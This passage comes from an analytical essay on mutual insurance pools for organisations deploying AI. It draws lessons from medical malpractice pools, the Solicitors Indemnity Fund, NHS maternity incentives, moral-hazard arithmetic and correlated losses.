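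Research on doctors suggests that past claims help predict future ones. In *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (2016), David Studdert, Michelle Mello and colleagues studied 66,426 claims paid on behalf of American doctors over ten years. About 1 percent of all doctors accounted for 32 percent of the claims. Doctors with three paid claims were about three times as likely to have another as doctors with one. Some of the doctors with more claims may simply have treated more patients or taken harder cases.

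Even so, a doctor with three paid claims had only about a 24 percent chance of another within two years. A pool would have good reason to inspect that doctor's practice, but a large surcharge would often fall on someone who would have no further paid claims in that period. The study also doesn't show whether a surcharge would make such doctors more careful.

### The Solicitors Indemnity Fund

Disputes over price helped end a compulsory pool for solicitors in England and Wales. The Law Society, their professional body, set up the Solicitors Indemnity Fund (SIF) in 1987 to cover every firm, according to *Post six year run-off cover and the Solicitors Indemnity Fund* (2022), a paper by the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which now regulates the profession. SIF insured the first £1 million of each claim.

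McCormack's *Groundhog Day?* (2014) explains that firms contributed to SIF according to their turnover and claims history. But the chairman of the City of London Law Society complained, in The Independent's *Splits in the profession*, that SIF could take little account of past claims or the risks of different kinds of work. Both accounts are partly true. By 1997, SIF had added surcharges to the contributions of 1,842 firms, but it gave firms with good records a discount of at most 20 percent.

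One surcharged firm, Williams Thompson, described its case in a 1997 feature by Verkaik and others. The firm dated from 1908 and knew of only one claim against it, which arose in 1991 from an overlooked diary note. It expected the claim to cost £83,000 at worst, but SIF settled it for £230,932 without consulting the firm. SIF then changed its formula in 1996, looked back at 1989 to 1992, and raised the firm's contribution by 75 percent for three years, which cost the firm about £54,000.

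Under the 1,082 rule, one claim gets a weight of about 3 percent. At that weight, a 75 percent surcharge would make sense only if the firm's record looked about 26 times as bad as the average. The firm's price for a further £1 million of commercial cover had fallen from £2,330 to £495. But that cover paid only for claims above SIF's limit, so a claim of £230,932 would hardly have affected its price.

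SIF would have had better grounds for charging more for conveyancing, the legal work of buying and selling property. Conveyancing accounted for 56 percent of claims by number and 67 percent by value, according to SIF's 1996 report. Firms reported 15,883 claims in 1995/96 alone, so SIF had plenty of data to measure the extra risk. A price based on type of work draws on the whole pool's claims, so it depends much less on one firm's luck. But it would have raised costs for small firms that relied on conveyancing, where competition had already pushed down fees.

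Large firms complained most loudly about subsidising other members of the Solicitors Indemnity Fund (SIF). The ten largest each paid about £1 million a year, and some City lawyers objected to paying more than £1 million for £1 million of cover. That comparison was a little unfair, because the limit applied to each claim and a firm could have several. But according to the Law Society Gazette, a review group consisting mainly of solicitors from outside the Law Society's Council agreed that the largest firms had consistently paid significantly more than their claims justified. The group also thought SIF was too lenient towards firms with poor records, which left less money for discounts to the others.

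Small firms were unhappy too, because their contributions had risen the most over nine years. John Lymbury, a former chairman of the Sole Practitioners Group, saw nothing wrong with the older system, in which firms with bad records paid far more, as in car insurance.

### Underpricing or the property market?

In December 1996, SIF's board learned that contributions for the seven years to 1993/94 would fall £248 million short of claims. The projected deficit had been £36 million a few months earlier. Adding two more recent years, whose claims were still coming in, raised the estimate to £454 million. SIF had bought no reinsurance for several years, so solicitors had to cover the shortfall themselves.

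David Ward, a former Law Society president who sat on the committee of inquiry, gave figures in Verkaik's feature that allow a rough breakdown for the first seven years.

| Seven years to 1993/94 | £ million |
|---|---|
| Net income | 1,287 |
| Claims without the exceptional rise in property claims | 1,200 |
| Extra cost of property claims | 335 |
| Shortfall | 248 |

After property prices collapsed, lenders that had lost money on loans sued the solicitors who had handled the purchases. Without the extra cost of these claims, SIF would have had a surplus of £87 million instead of a shortfall.

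SIF's pricing was still at fault, because contributions about 19 percent higher would have covered everything. A Law Society Gazette article defending SIF dated the lenders' "onslaught" from early 1992, so SIF had time to raise its prices for at least the last of the seven years. Its underwriter was anxious not to burden the profession and, Ward wrote, turned out to be too optimistic. SIF also credited members in advance for investment income it expected to earn.

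SIF's forecasts made the problem harder to see. It had assumed that open claims would cost 20 to 30 percent less than their estimated maximum, but later decided that it could justify no more than 10 percent. The projected deficit grew by £212 million in 1996. Worsening claims explain about £71 million of this, and the change of assumption probably explains most of the rest. Claims rose because of the property slump, but solicitors got the bill years later because SIF's pricing and forecasts had been too optimistic. Some of those who paid had not been in practice when the shortfall arose.

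The £454 million estimate turned out to be too high. The shortfall had dropped to £209 million by August 1999, after a first instalment of £72 million, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *SIF shortfall drops*. The Law Society Gazette later reported that SIF had a surplus that might exceed £100 million and that the Law Society's Council had voted to refund £50 million. Part of the apparent underpricing therefore never existed, and any division of the blame is approximate.

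The review group still favoured a reformed mutual fund, because the evidence it received suggested that this would be cheapest for the profession as a whole. The Council narrowly agreed, voting 32 to 29 to keep a compulsory fund, according to the Law Society Gazette. But in a 1999 postal ballot, solicitors voted by 19,795 to 8,303 for the open market, as Insurance Age's *Solicitors vote in favour of PI on the market* reported. SIF stopped covering practising firms in September 2000.

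Most firms paid substantially less in the first year of the open market, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Market triumphs in first year*. But insurance prices were unusually low that year, and SIF's final contributions had been unusually high.

The new system did not end the subsidies either. Firms that no insurer wanted could spend up to two years in an "assigned risks pool", which charged them 25 percent of their gross fees and made them improve their management. The commercial insurers had to cover the pool's losses and could pass the cost on to their other customers. Charles River Associates' *Review of SRA client financial protection arrangements* (2010) found that the pool usually held 50 to 70 firms but had 320 by 2009/10. The annual cost of its claims rose from about £5 million for much of its existence to more than £40 million in 2008/09.

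### CRICO's discounts for training

To offer a practice discount, a pool needs evidence that the practice works. It can collect that evidence from many members together, so it doesn't have to wait for each member to build up a record.

In 2001 CRICO, the Harvard hospitals' pool, began to charge anaesthesiologists 6 percent less if they had trained at a simulation centre, according to *Malpractice Insurance Carrier Provides Premium Incentive for Simulation-Based Training* (McCarthy and Cooper, 2007). The eight-hour course took doctors through four realistic emergencies and then had them discuss videos of their responses. They had to return every three years to keep the discount. CRICO's actuaries later compared claims for doctors who had and had not taken the course, and CRICO raised the discount to 19 percent in 2007.

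This comparison is weak evidence, because relatively few doctors had not done the training and they may have differed in other ways. McCarthy was CRICO's chief executive and Cooper ran the simulation centre, and their article gives no claims figures. McCarthy writes in *An Essential Tool for Patient Safety* that the first discount was 10 percent, or about $500, and that it was enough to get every anaesthesiologist to take part. The discount may not have been what persuaded them, because it was small and the heads of the anaesthesia departments had asked for the scheme and supported it with their own money.

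In 2003, CRICO began offering obstetricians 10 percent off their premiums, which saved them about $6,500 on a typical premium of $65,000. The board committed almost $4 million to the discount over five years. CRICO's paid obstetric claims averaged more than $1.2 million, so the discount would pay for itself if it prevented four of them.

Simulation training may well have reduced malpractice claims. *Association of Simulation Training With Rates of Medical Malpractice Claims Among Obstetrician-Gynecologists* (2021) followed 292 doctors with the same insurer, which *Medical Simulators Can Prevent Med Mal Claims* (2021) links to CRICO. Their claims fell from 11.2 to 5.7 per 100 doctor-years after training. When only the two years before and the two years after the course are compared, the rate fell from 9.2 to 5.4.

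The study had no comparison group of untrained doctors, so it can't separate the course's effect from that of other improvements in obstetrics over the same years. Doctors who attended three or more sessions had 1.3 claims per 100 doctor-years, compared with 6.3 for those who attended one, but doctors who keep attending may have been more careful to begin with. The severity of injuries and the size of payments did not change significantly.

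A better comparison comes from *Decreasing Malpractice Claims by Reducing Preventable Perinatal Harm*, which found that claims over births fell significantly in hospitals that took part in a safety programme that included simulation training. Other malpractice claims in the same hospitals did not fall significantly. General changes in the law or in how the hospitals handled claims would probably have affected both kinds of claim.

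Both studies are about training, however, and neither tests whether doctors needed a discount to attend. More than 90 percent of eligible staff took part in the obstetric scheme, according to *Early warning system promotes OB safety*. With so many taking part, the discount hardly separates safe doctors from careless ones and is mostly a surcharge on the few who refuse. By 2008 CRICO's hospitals were moving towards making simulation training a condition of practising there.

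### The NHS scheme and its false declarations

NHS Resolution, the public body that covers English hospital trusts for negligence claims, says that each trust has paid an extra 10 percent on top of its maternity contribution since 2018. A trust that carries out all ten of the scheme's safety actions gets the extra 10 percent back, plus a share of any money that other trusts forfeit.

Trusts certify their own compliance, according to HFMA's *Maternity safety*, an article from the association for NHS finance staff. Over the first four years, 24 trusts had to repay money after wrongly certifying their compliance, 18 of them more than once, according to the BBC's *NHS trust wrongly claimed £5m for maternity care*. They included Shrewsbury and Telford, Morecambe Bay, East Kent and Nottingham, all of which had poor maternity safety records. Patient Safety Learning's *Hospitals forced to repay millions*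 gives the total repayment for seven trusts as £8.5 million.

Some of these trusts may have misread the requirements, but the rules also made false claims tempting. A trust that completed nine of the ten actions lost its rebate and could get only a smaller sum to help it improve, so interpreting the tenth generously could gain it hundreds of thousands of pounds. Repayment is also a weak deterrent. If a trust wrongly claims £1 million and has an even chance of being caught, it keeps £500,000 on average. A penalty on top of repayment would help, but it would take more money from maternity units that already needed to improve.

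NHS Resolution's evaluation of the scheme's first six years was more positive. *Maternity (Perinatal) Incentive Scheme Year 8* reports that the scheme made trusts' boards pay more attention to maternity care and that compliance improved substantially. It also calls the financial incentive "crucial". But NHS Resolution's own staff carried out the evaluation, with help from researchers at Cambridge. Better compliance is also less reassuring in a scheme with so many false declarations, and it doesn't show that fewer babies were injured.

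CRICO's practice was easier to check because the simulation centre knew which doctors had attended. A pool that wants to give discounts to AI deployers should likewise base them on practices that someone other than the member can verify.

### Pricing AI before the claims arrive

Because AI insurance claims are few and soon out of date, Trout and colleagues want insurers to base prices on test scores, the system's specifications and safeguards, and usage data from model providers. They also want a standard rating schedule for AI agents, modelled on the one American insurers use to grade towns' fire protection.

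Testing an AI system largely solves the problem of small numbers. A hospital that averages one malpractice claim a year would need about a thousand years to reach 1,082 claims. If its AI system makes an error in 1 percent of discharge letters, a test on 108,200 letters would produce about that many errors, and a computer might run it in a day. But the pool pays for injuries, which the test doesn't measure. Most wrong letters may be harmless or caught by a pharmacist, and the rare lethal one may involve a kind of patient that the test left out.

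A system's permissions affect the size of a possible loss more directly. Xu and colleagues estimate the expected loss from an agent's task as:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a claim, v is how far the loss can be traced to the agent, and ρ is the share of the loss that the customer keeps. S is the size of the loss, D the deductible, C the payment limit, and E the average over possible losses. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of wiping a database, at a cost of $500,000. With a $50,000 deductible and a $300,000 limit, the insurer would pay at most $300,000. If v is 0.8 and ρ is 0.1, the insurer's expected loss is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $300,000, or $4,320. If the customer takes away the agent's permission to delete records, p falls to almost zero for this kind of loss, and the insurer can justify a much lower premium.

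Xu and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated set of customers. When every user of the same product paid the same price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms got a subsidy of up to $55,000. Pricing by customer, task and the agent's actions cut the average error from $17,700 to $569. This result is partly circular, because the researchers' rules generated the losses that their method predicted. The simulation shows how large the subsidies could be if the rules are right, but it doesn't show that an insurer could price real claims to within $569.

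The paper's other result may matter more to a pool. More accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses, which fell only when the same risk signals triggered a human review or moved the agent into a safe test environment before it acted. On 1,000 real records of coding agents, these measures cut the average of the worst 5 percent of estimated losses by 72 percent.

Once money depends on any of these measures, members will have a reason to game them. Test scores are probably the easiest to game. A hospital could tune its system to the test questions, or turn on an expensive extra check only for the test. It could also take the test many times and submit only the best result. If its system averages 100 errors in 10,000 letters, the best of 20 tests on fresh letters will have about 81 errors. The pool should therefore keep its questions secret, run the test itself on the live system without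 notice, and count every attempt.

Permissions are harder to fake, but a member could promise narrow ones at renewal and widen them a month later, so the pool would need an automatic alert when they change. A deployer charged per request could understate its usage by putting ten letters into one request, or by sending half its work to a second provider that doesn't report to the pool. Charging a hospital per patient discharged and a lender per application would be safer, because both already count these for other reasons.

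A new pool of AI deployers should start with a flat charge per unit of work, set separately for each type of use, so that a lender doesn't pay the same rate as an airline with a chatbot. It could add discounts for safeguards the pool can verify itself, such as narrow permissions. After poor test results or a second serious claim, the pool should first inspect the member, and raise its price only if the inspectors find a fault that the member won't fix.

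## How sharing losses changes the care members take

An uninsured hospital that prints the wrong dose in a discharge letter pays for the harm itself. If the hospital belongs to a pool, the other members pay most of the bill, so it has less reason to prevent the mistake. Insurers call this moral hazard, and its severity depends on how much of their own losses members still bear.

### What a safeguard is worth to one member

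Suppose a safeguard costs c a year and cuts the yearly chance of a loss L from p to q. An uninsured firm that looks only at its average costs will buy the safeguard if:

c < (p − q) × L

Suppose a hospital's AI-written discharge letters have a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $5 million claim, and that having a pharmacist check the letters would cut that chance to 1 percent. The check would save the hospital an average of $50,000 a year (0.01 × $5 million), so it is worth buying if it costs less than that.

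In a pool of n equal members with no retention, the hospital pays only 1/n of its own loss. It will buy the check only if c is below (p − q)L/n, which is $500 in a pool of 100. The other 99 members get the remaining $49,500 of the benefit. A retention of R restores part of the incentive:

c < (p − q) × [R + (L − R)/n]

The part in square brackets is the member's effective share of its loss, which is the amount it retains plus the amount it bears as one of the pool's owners (von Bieberstein, Feess and colleagues, 2019, *Moral Hazard, Risk Sharing, and the Optimal Pool Size*). With a $500,000 retention and 100 members, this share is $545,000, and the check is worth $5,450 to the hospital.

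| The hospital's cover | Its share of a $5 million loss | Most it would pay for the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Pool of 100, no retention | $50,000 | $500 |
| Pool of 100, $500,000 retention | $545,000 | $5,450 |
| Pool of 9, $500,000 retention | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Commercial policy at a fixed price, $500,000 retention | $500,000 | $5,000 |

As part-owner of a pool of 100, the hospital would pay only $450 more than it would under a commercial policy. Danzon's argument that pool members have stronger incentives to manage their risks therefore holds for the pool as a whole but hardly for any single member. The argument is stronger for a pool of nine, the size of San Francisco's MPC.

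Now suppose the pharmacist's check costs $20,000. If all 100 hospitals buy it, each spends $20,000 and saves $50,000. But a hospital would do even better by skipping the check while the others buy it, because it would save $20,000 and add only $5,450 to its own expected costs. The members therefore have good reason to vote for a rule requiring the check, even though none of them would buy it without the rule.

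Financial incentives wouldn't work in place of a rule. A hospital would choose to pay $20,000 for the check only if its retention were almost $2 million, and many clinics couldn't survive a bill that size. Experience rating would add less than $200 to the incentive, because the 1,082 rule gives a member with a 2 percent chance of a claim a weight of less than half a percent.

A pool can therefore sort safeguards by cost. Members will buy safeguards that cost less than $5,450 for their own benefit, so the pool only needs to recommend them. The pool has to require safeguards that cost between $5,450 and $50,000, and inspect for them. Safeguards that need ongoing staff time, such as human review and testing before each update, are likely to be in this range. Above $50,000, a safeguard costs more than it saves in claims, although it may still be worth having if many injured people never claim.

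The arithmetic leaves out costs that a pool can't share. If a lawsuit would also cost the hospital $2 million in lost patients and managers' time, the check is worth another $20,000 to it, and it will probably buy the check without any rule. These unshared costs may be why insured lawyers still seem careful. No one interviewed for Baker and Swedloff's article in the *Connecticut Insurance Law Journal* suggested that lawyers took less care because they had insurance. The article concludes that thinking about insurance made them, if anything, more careful. Lawyers are unlikely to tell a researcher that insurance made them careless, but a large law firm does depend on its reputation. A lender whose rejected applicants never find out about a biased model has much less to lose, so the pessimistic figures fit it better.

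Economists have reached different conclusions about how large a pool can grow before moral hazard ruins it. Lee and Ligon modelled pools that cover their members' losses in full. Under certain assumptions about people's attitudes to risk, members made less effort as the pool grew, and almost none in very large pools. Von Bieberstein and colleagues let the pool set a retention, the share of a loss that members bear themselves. They found that a larger pool needs a higher retention to get the same effort, but that the benefit of spreading risk more widely always outweighs this drawback. Their result assumes identical members and no running costs. In practice, members of a larger pool are also less likely to know one another.

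### What members can see of one another

A rule that every member wants to break is only as effective as the pool's ability to catch violations. *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions*, a 1991 paper by Richard Arnott and Joseph Stiglitz, shows how much monitoring matters when people's insurance leaves them exposed to some risk and their friends and relatives help one another without the insurer's knowledge. This help is beneficial if the friends can observe one another's efforts perfectly, but it does harm if they know no more than the insurer about how careful each person is, because it then weakens the incentive to take care that the insurer had left in place.

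A hospital could undo its pool's retention in much the same way by buying a separate policy to cover it. The pharmacist's check would then be worth only $450 to the hospital, so a pool should forbid such policies.

Smith and Stutzer (1995), in *A Theory of Mutual Formation and Moral Hazard*, use a formal model and the history of the industry to argue that mutual insurers arose as an efficient response to moral hazard and to uncertainty about how large everyone's losses would be. A mutual can adjust what members pay once losses are known, so it doesn't have to guess the right price in advance. Their theory gives a reason to form a pool, but it doesn't imply that members will be as careful as uninsured firms.

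Lawyers' pools have an advantage in monitoring because their members stay for a long time and come to know one another well. Of the 21 firms that founded BAR, the New York pool, four had dissolved and two had merged into firms with other insurance by the time Baker and Swedloff wrote. The other 15 were still members after 36 years. Long membership also gives the pool more time to recover what it spends on preventing losses.

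Sharing losses also makes expulsion more frightening, at least in principle. A hospital that skips the $20,000 check saves $14,550 a year, after allowing for its own share of the extra risk. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the penalty must exceed $145,500 to make skipping unprofitable on average. Expulsion is a large enough penalty if replacement cover would cost an extra $30,000 a year for five years, or $150,000 in total. If a commercial insurer offers the hospital a better price, the only penalty is embarrassment. If automatic records showed every missing check, a fine of $15,000 would be enough.

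There is some evidence that continuous monitoring changes behaviour. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them for the chance to earn discounts by driving carefully. They were safer than other drivers to begin with, and became 30 percent safer once monitored. The prospect of a discount may account for part of that improvement.

The operators of American nuclear power plants monitor one another more closely than any law firms do. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). An operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy. INPO inspects and grades its members' plants, and NEIL considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but when that failed, it once brought about the dismissal of a plant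 owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damning information to the federal regulator.

The threat worked because the regulator could revoke a licence. A pool of hospitals or banks could rely on its members' regulators in the same way, but most employers don't need a licence to screen job applicants. Nuclear operators also knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, whereas a hospital can survive another hospital's scandal fairly easily.

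Member ownership does not guarantee good monitoring. *Moral Hazard in a Mutual Health Insurance System*, by Guinnane and Streb, studies the Knappschaften, associations through which German miners insured one another against accident, illness and old age. Sick pay tempted miners to feign illness, and the associations' attempts to stop this between 1867 and 1914 were "at best imperfect". The temptation was stronger than in a liability pool, because a miner who feigned illness got paid time off, whereas a hospital gains nothing from a patient's injury. But miners could more easily notice a healthy colleague at home than one hospital can notice another's unread letters.

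### Does malpractice liability make doctors more careful?

The formula assumes that the prospect of paying damages makes people careful, but the evidence for this is weak for doctors. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and concluded that most found no significant link between a greater risk of liability and better care.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue over their treatment but family members treated there could. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. The government paid any damages, so the doctors had none of their own money at stake. They still seem to have ordered more treatment when the patient could sue, and the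 extra treatment seems to have done little good.

The best evidence that liability does make care safer comes from five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that hospitals' rates of avoidable complications gradually rose in those states compared with states that had no new caps. Hospitals may respond to liability more than individual doctors do because they can change staffing, equipment and procedures.

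Nearly all the doctors in these studies had insurance or an employer that paid claims against them, so moral hazard could explain the weak effect of liability. Or doctors may already be about as careful as they know how to be. Either way, a pool shouldn't count on the fear of lawsuits to make individual doctors check AI-written letters.

Comparisons between states could also miss the main way liability improved anaesthesia. Harvard's monitoring standards grew out of malpractice costs at its hospitals but soon spread across the country. A study comparing states with high and low liability would find little difference if doctors in both adopted the same monitors. Liability may do more good by giving a pool a reason to look for better rules than by making individual members afraid of being sued.

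### When insurance can reduce harm

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recognizes that uninsured firms may take too little care because they can't pay for the harm they cause, underestimate rare disasters, expect a government rescue, or cut corners to keep up with competitors. Insurance reduces care through moral hazard but increases it through the insurer's inspections, conditions and research. It reduces harm only if the increase in care is larger than the reduction, and it can improve on having no insurance only if the uninsured firm was taking too little care.

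A pool can make a firm more careful if the firm is too poor to pay for the harm it could cause. Suppose a start-up that screens tenants has $300,000 in assets and faces the same risk as the hospital. Uninsured, it can lose at most $300,000, so a safeguard that cuts the risk from 2 to 1 percent is worth only $3,000 to it. In a pool of 100 with a $200,000 retention, the safeguard is worth $2,480. The pool barely weakens the start-up's incentive, and injured people can collect $5 million instead of $300,000. If the pool also requires the start-up to buy a $20,000 safeguard, the start-up becomes more careful than it was without insurance. A rich hospital would have bought that safeguard without insurance, so the same rule only restores its earlier level of care.

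The start-up, however, has little reason to join. Its expected cost without insurance is 2 percent of $300,000, or $6,000 a year, while the pool would have to charge it about $96,000. Trout therefore argues that such firms will buy cover only if the law requires it. Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which Trout cites, examined an insurance requirement that made it harder for Texas oil and gas producers to escape liability through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially and they produced less, while most large ones were unaffected. Some of the benefit came from less drilling, and a compulsory AI pool might likewise work partly by discouraging firms that couldn't pay for their mistakes.

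Trout expects much less benefit where accidents are small and frequent, or where the victims are the firm's own customers. Customers can take their business elsewhere, which gives the firm a reason to be careful whatever its insurance. Insurers also give small policies little attention. The pollution research Trout reviews fits this pattern. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased it and at best reduced it slightly, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced them.

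The tank research is a warning to pools as well. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that costly leaks fell by more than 20 percent when one state closed its public clean-up fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance priced by risk. The comparison was with a public fund that did not price by risk, so it doesn't show that insured owners were more careful than uninsured ones. But a pool that charged every member the same and never inspected anyone would be much like that fund.

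Many deployers' losses seem to belong in Trout's unpromising category. Jake Moffatt, for example, was Air Canada's customer and lost a few hundred dollars. Passengers will complain to an airline whose chatbot often misleads them, so a pool could add little. But customers can punish only the faults they notice, and Trout acknowledges that firms tend to take too little care when buyers can't judge a product's safety. A pool can contribute more in such cases, which include biased lending, as long as it looks for errors itself instead of waiting for complaints.

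Trout proposes requiring a few leading AI developers, rather than deployers, to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for catastrophes, preferably from a mutual that they own. Trout predicts that a broader requirement for developers and deployers to insure many kinds of harm, with limits of around $100 million, would do little to reduce harm. One reason is that commercial insurers would compete for many small customers and learn little about the risk until claims came in. A deployers' pool that ran the same tests on every member's system could avoid some of these problems.

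### The case against insurers as regulators

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the case for insurers as regulators in an article published by the Cato Institute. They point out that good rules require information about how people behave, and that government officials have no particular advantage in getting it and aren't paid by results, whereas an insurer that misjudges its customers loses money.

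The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think this case is overstated. In their view, most of what insurers do to make policyholders careful only limits a problem that insurance created. In the hospital example, a pool that forces the hospital to buy a $20,000 check has only got it to do what it would have done uninsured. Similarly, they say retentions work because that part of the loss isn't insured. Trout concedes that they have a point, but replies that even a small retention can change behaviour out of proportion to its size.

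Few deployers face a real choice between a pool and paying for everything themselves. Many would otherwise buy a commercial policy, and some couldn't pay a large claim. For these members, a pool that requires sensible precautions can improve on the alternative. Baker and Swedloff also note that if insurers manage moral hazard well, the main effect of insurance may be more control over policyholders rather than more losses. Whether that control makes anyone safer depends on how the insurer uses it.

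Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that competition discourages prevention. An insurer may spend heavily to make a customer safer, and a rival may then offer that customer a lower price. A pool with loyal members should have less of this problem. Trout cites research on Swiss buildings insurance in which monopoly insurers invested more in prevention.

However, a pool that covers most of a profession could be tempted not to introduce better safeguards. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a defendant with the usual practice in its field, so if the pool introduces a better safeguard, members that haven't adopted it become easier to sue. Trout warns that a dominant insurer may therefore help its worst customers reach the usual standard but avoid raising that standard for everyone. Professionals sometimes raise it anyway, as the Harvard anaesthetists did.

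In later work on AI that draws on the record of cyber insurance, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will be able to price AI risks in ways that encourage firms to reduce them, because it is hard to judge how safe one firm's technology is. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurance is profitable even though insurers rely on rough measures such as a company's size and sector. Cyber insurers have also agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login, and now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires.

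Profits are poor evidence of safety, though, because an insurer can make money from customers who suffer frequent attacks if it charges them enough. The shared requirements are a better answer to Schwarcz and Wolff, because an insurer can insist on a safeguard without knowing exactly what it is worth.

Trout also replies that even a crude premium can restrain how much a firm uses AI, if the premium rises with use. This could matter a lot while use is growing quickly. Suppose the hospital's 2 percent risk comes from 50,000 letters a year. If it doubles the number of letters, expected losses rise by $100,000. Under a flat yearly charge, the hospital bears only about $10,900 of that increase. A charge of $1.80 a letter would add $90,000 to its bill, and it would expect to pay another $10,000 through its retention, so it would bear the full $100,000.

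The charge would have to follow use closely. If the pool based each bill on the number of AI-written letters in the previous year, a hospital that increased its use tenfold would get nine-tenths of its cover free until renewal. If an AI system makes fewer mistakes than tired doctors do, charging for AI-written letters but not for handwritten ones would also discourage the safer method.

All these incentives also depend on the law holding someone liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that compulsory insurance can't replace liability, because premiums will stop reflecting the risk if firms don't have to pay for the harm. The same problem arises where the law is clear but victims don't sue. If only one in twenty people harmed by a biased model claims, a safeguard that prevents $50,000 of harm saves the lender and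 its pool $2,500 between them.

### Would a pool let developers off?

A hospital can choose which program to buy, limit what it does and check its output, but it usually can't repair the underlying model. If three-quarters of the errors come from the model, even perfect care by the hospital may prevent only the other quarter, unless its staff catch the model's errors before they reach patients. The developer has to fix the model, and a pool could weaken or strengthen the developer's reasons to do so.

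A pool weakens those reasons if it pays quietly. A hospital that would probably sue its supplier or cancel the contract after losing $5 million of its own money has far less at stake if it loses only $545,000. A patient whom the pool has paid in full has little reason to sue anyone. Members may also prefer to avoid publicity. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies started to come out. Trout recounts that other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

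But a pool can be a much stronger opponent than a single hospital. An insurer that pays a claim can generally take over the policyholder's right to recover the money from whoever else was responsible (subrogation). In the discharge letter case, the pool would have $4.5 million to recover, and it would have other members' files. If those files showed the same wrong dose at thirty hospitals, the product would be a more likely cause than any one hospital's settings.

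The pool takes over the hospital's contract as well, including the usual cap of 12 months' fees on what the supplier owes. Suppose all 100 members pay $300,000 a year for the same program, and the developer could halve the risk with a repair costing $1 million a year. The repair would prevent $5 million in expected losses but save the developer only $300,000 in payments to its customers (100 × 0.01 × $300,000), so the developer would not make it unless it feared losing sales. If the members had negotiated a cap of $2 million each, the repair would save the developer $2 million, and it would have good reason to make it.

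Members should therefore bargain before anything goes wrong. They could ask for an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to cover certain claims against its customers. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI announced indemnities for business customers facing copyright claims over AI output. Those promises would not have helped a lender accused of discrimination or a hospital that gave a patient the wrong dose, but they do show that suppliers will accept some legal risk when worried customers hesitate to buy. Microsoft's indemnity applied only if customers used the safety filters built into its products, so an indemnity can also encourage deployers to take care.

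Weil and Arnold favour letting developers, users and the companies between them divide liability by contract, and argue that better information about risks would help them do it well. They make an exception for harm to outsiders, such as the job applicants suing Workday, who have no contract through which to bargain. A pool that settles such a claim should keep its right to recover the supplier's share.

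Large hospitals may be able to negotiate better terms alone, but a small clinic usually has to accept the standard contract. American hospitals already buy many supplies through joint purchasing groups, so some joint bargaining is possible. Where competition law makes that risky, the pool could publish a template contract and let each member decide whether to insist on it. Besides a higher limit, the contract could require the supplier to give notice before it changes the model, hand over logs after an incident, and repair serious faults by a fixed date.

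A higher limit is worth little if the supplier can't pay. Many AI products come from small companies that rely on a much larger company's model, and their contracts may let them recover almost nothing from that company. The pool could advise members to buy only from suppliers that carry enough liability insurance. It should also be cautious about letting developers join, because American courts generally don't allow an insurer to recover a loss from its own policyholder when the policy covers that loss.

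## What happens when many members suffer losses at once

Pooling works because one member's bad year usually coincides with good years for the others. Correlated losses, which hit many members at once because they share a cause, remove that advantage. If a fault in a shared AI model leads to claims against fifty members in the same month, the pool can run out of money even if every member was careful.

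### Why extra members stop helping

Let s be the standard deviation of one member's yearly loss, a measure of how far the loss typically strays from its average. In a pool of n members, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the average loss per member is:

s² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r]

Here r is the correlation between any two members' losses. It is 0 if their losses are independent and 1 if they always suffer together. As the pool grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the second approaches r.

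Suppose each hospital in a pool has a 1 percent chance a year of a $10 million claim. Each hospital then loses $100,000 a year on average, and the standard deviation of its annual loss, s, is about $995,000. The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss per member.

| Members | Independent losses | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $222,000 | $311,000 |
| 200 | $70,000 | $233,000 |
| 2,000 | $22,000 | $224,000 |

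In a pool of 200 hospitals, a correlation of only 0.05 between members' losses more than triples the uncertainty, and adding another 1,800 hospitals barely reduces it. However large the pool grows, the uncertainty never falls below $222,000, the same level as in a pool of 20 hospitals with independent losses. In general, a pool whose members' losses have correlation r always has at least as much uncertainty as a pool of 1/r members with independent losses.

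The standard deviation also gives little idea of what a bad year looks like. A correlation of 0.05 could come from a shared fault that appears about once in 120 years and gives each hospital a one in four chance of a claim. In most years, the pool of 200 would see one or two claims and look well funded. In a year when the fault appeared, it would see about 50 claims and owe $500 million, or 25 years of contributions at $20 million a year. If losses were independent, $60 million would cover every claim in all but about one year in 230.

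The pool probably couldn't see this risk in its past claims, because it would have a better than three in four chance of getting through its first 30 years without a year when many members suffer losses at once.

### Ireland's solicitors and the property crash

In 2007, Ireland's Solicitors' Mutual Defence Fund insured more than half the profession and held over €23 million in reserves, about four times its claims exposure for that year, according to Dorgan, who later oversaw its closure to new business. Claims then rose from about 200 a year to 501 in 2008 and 1,109 in 2009.

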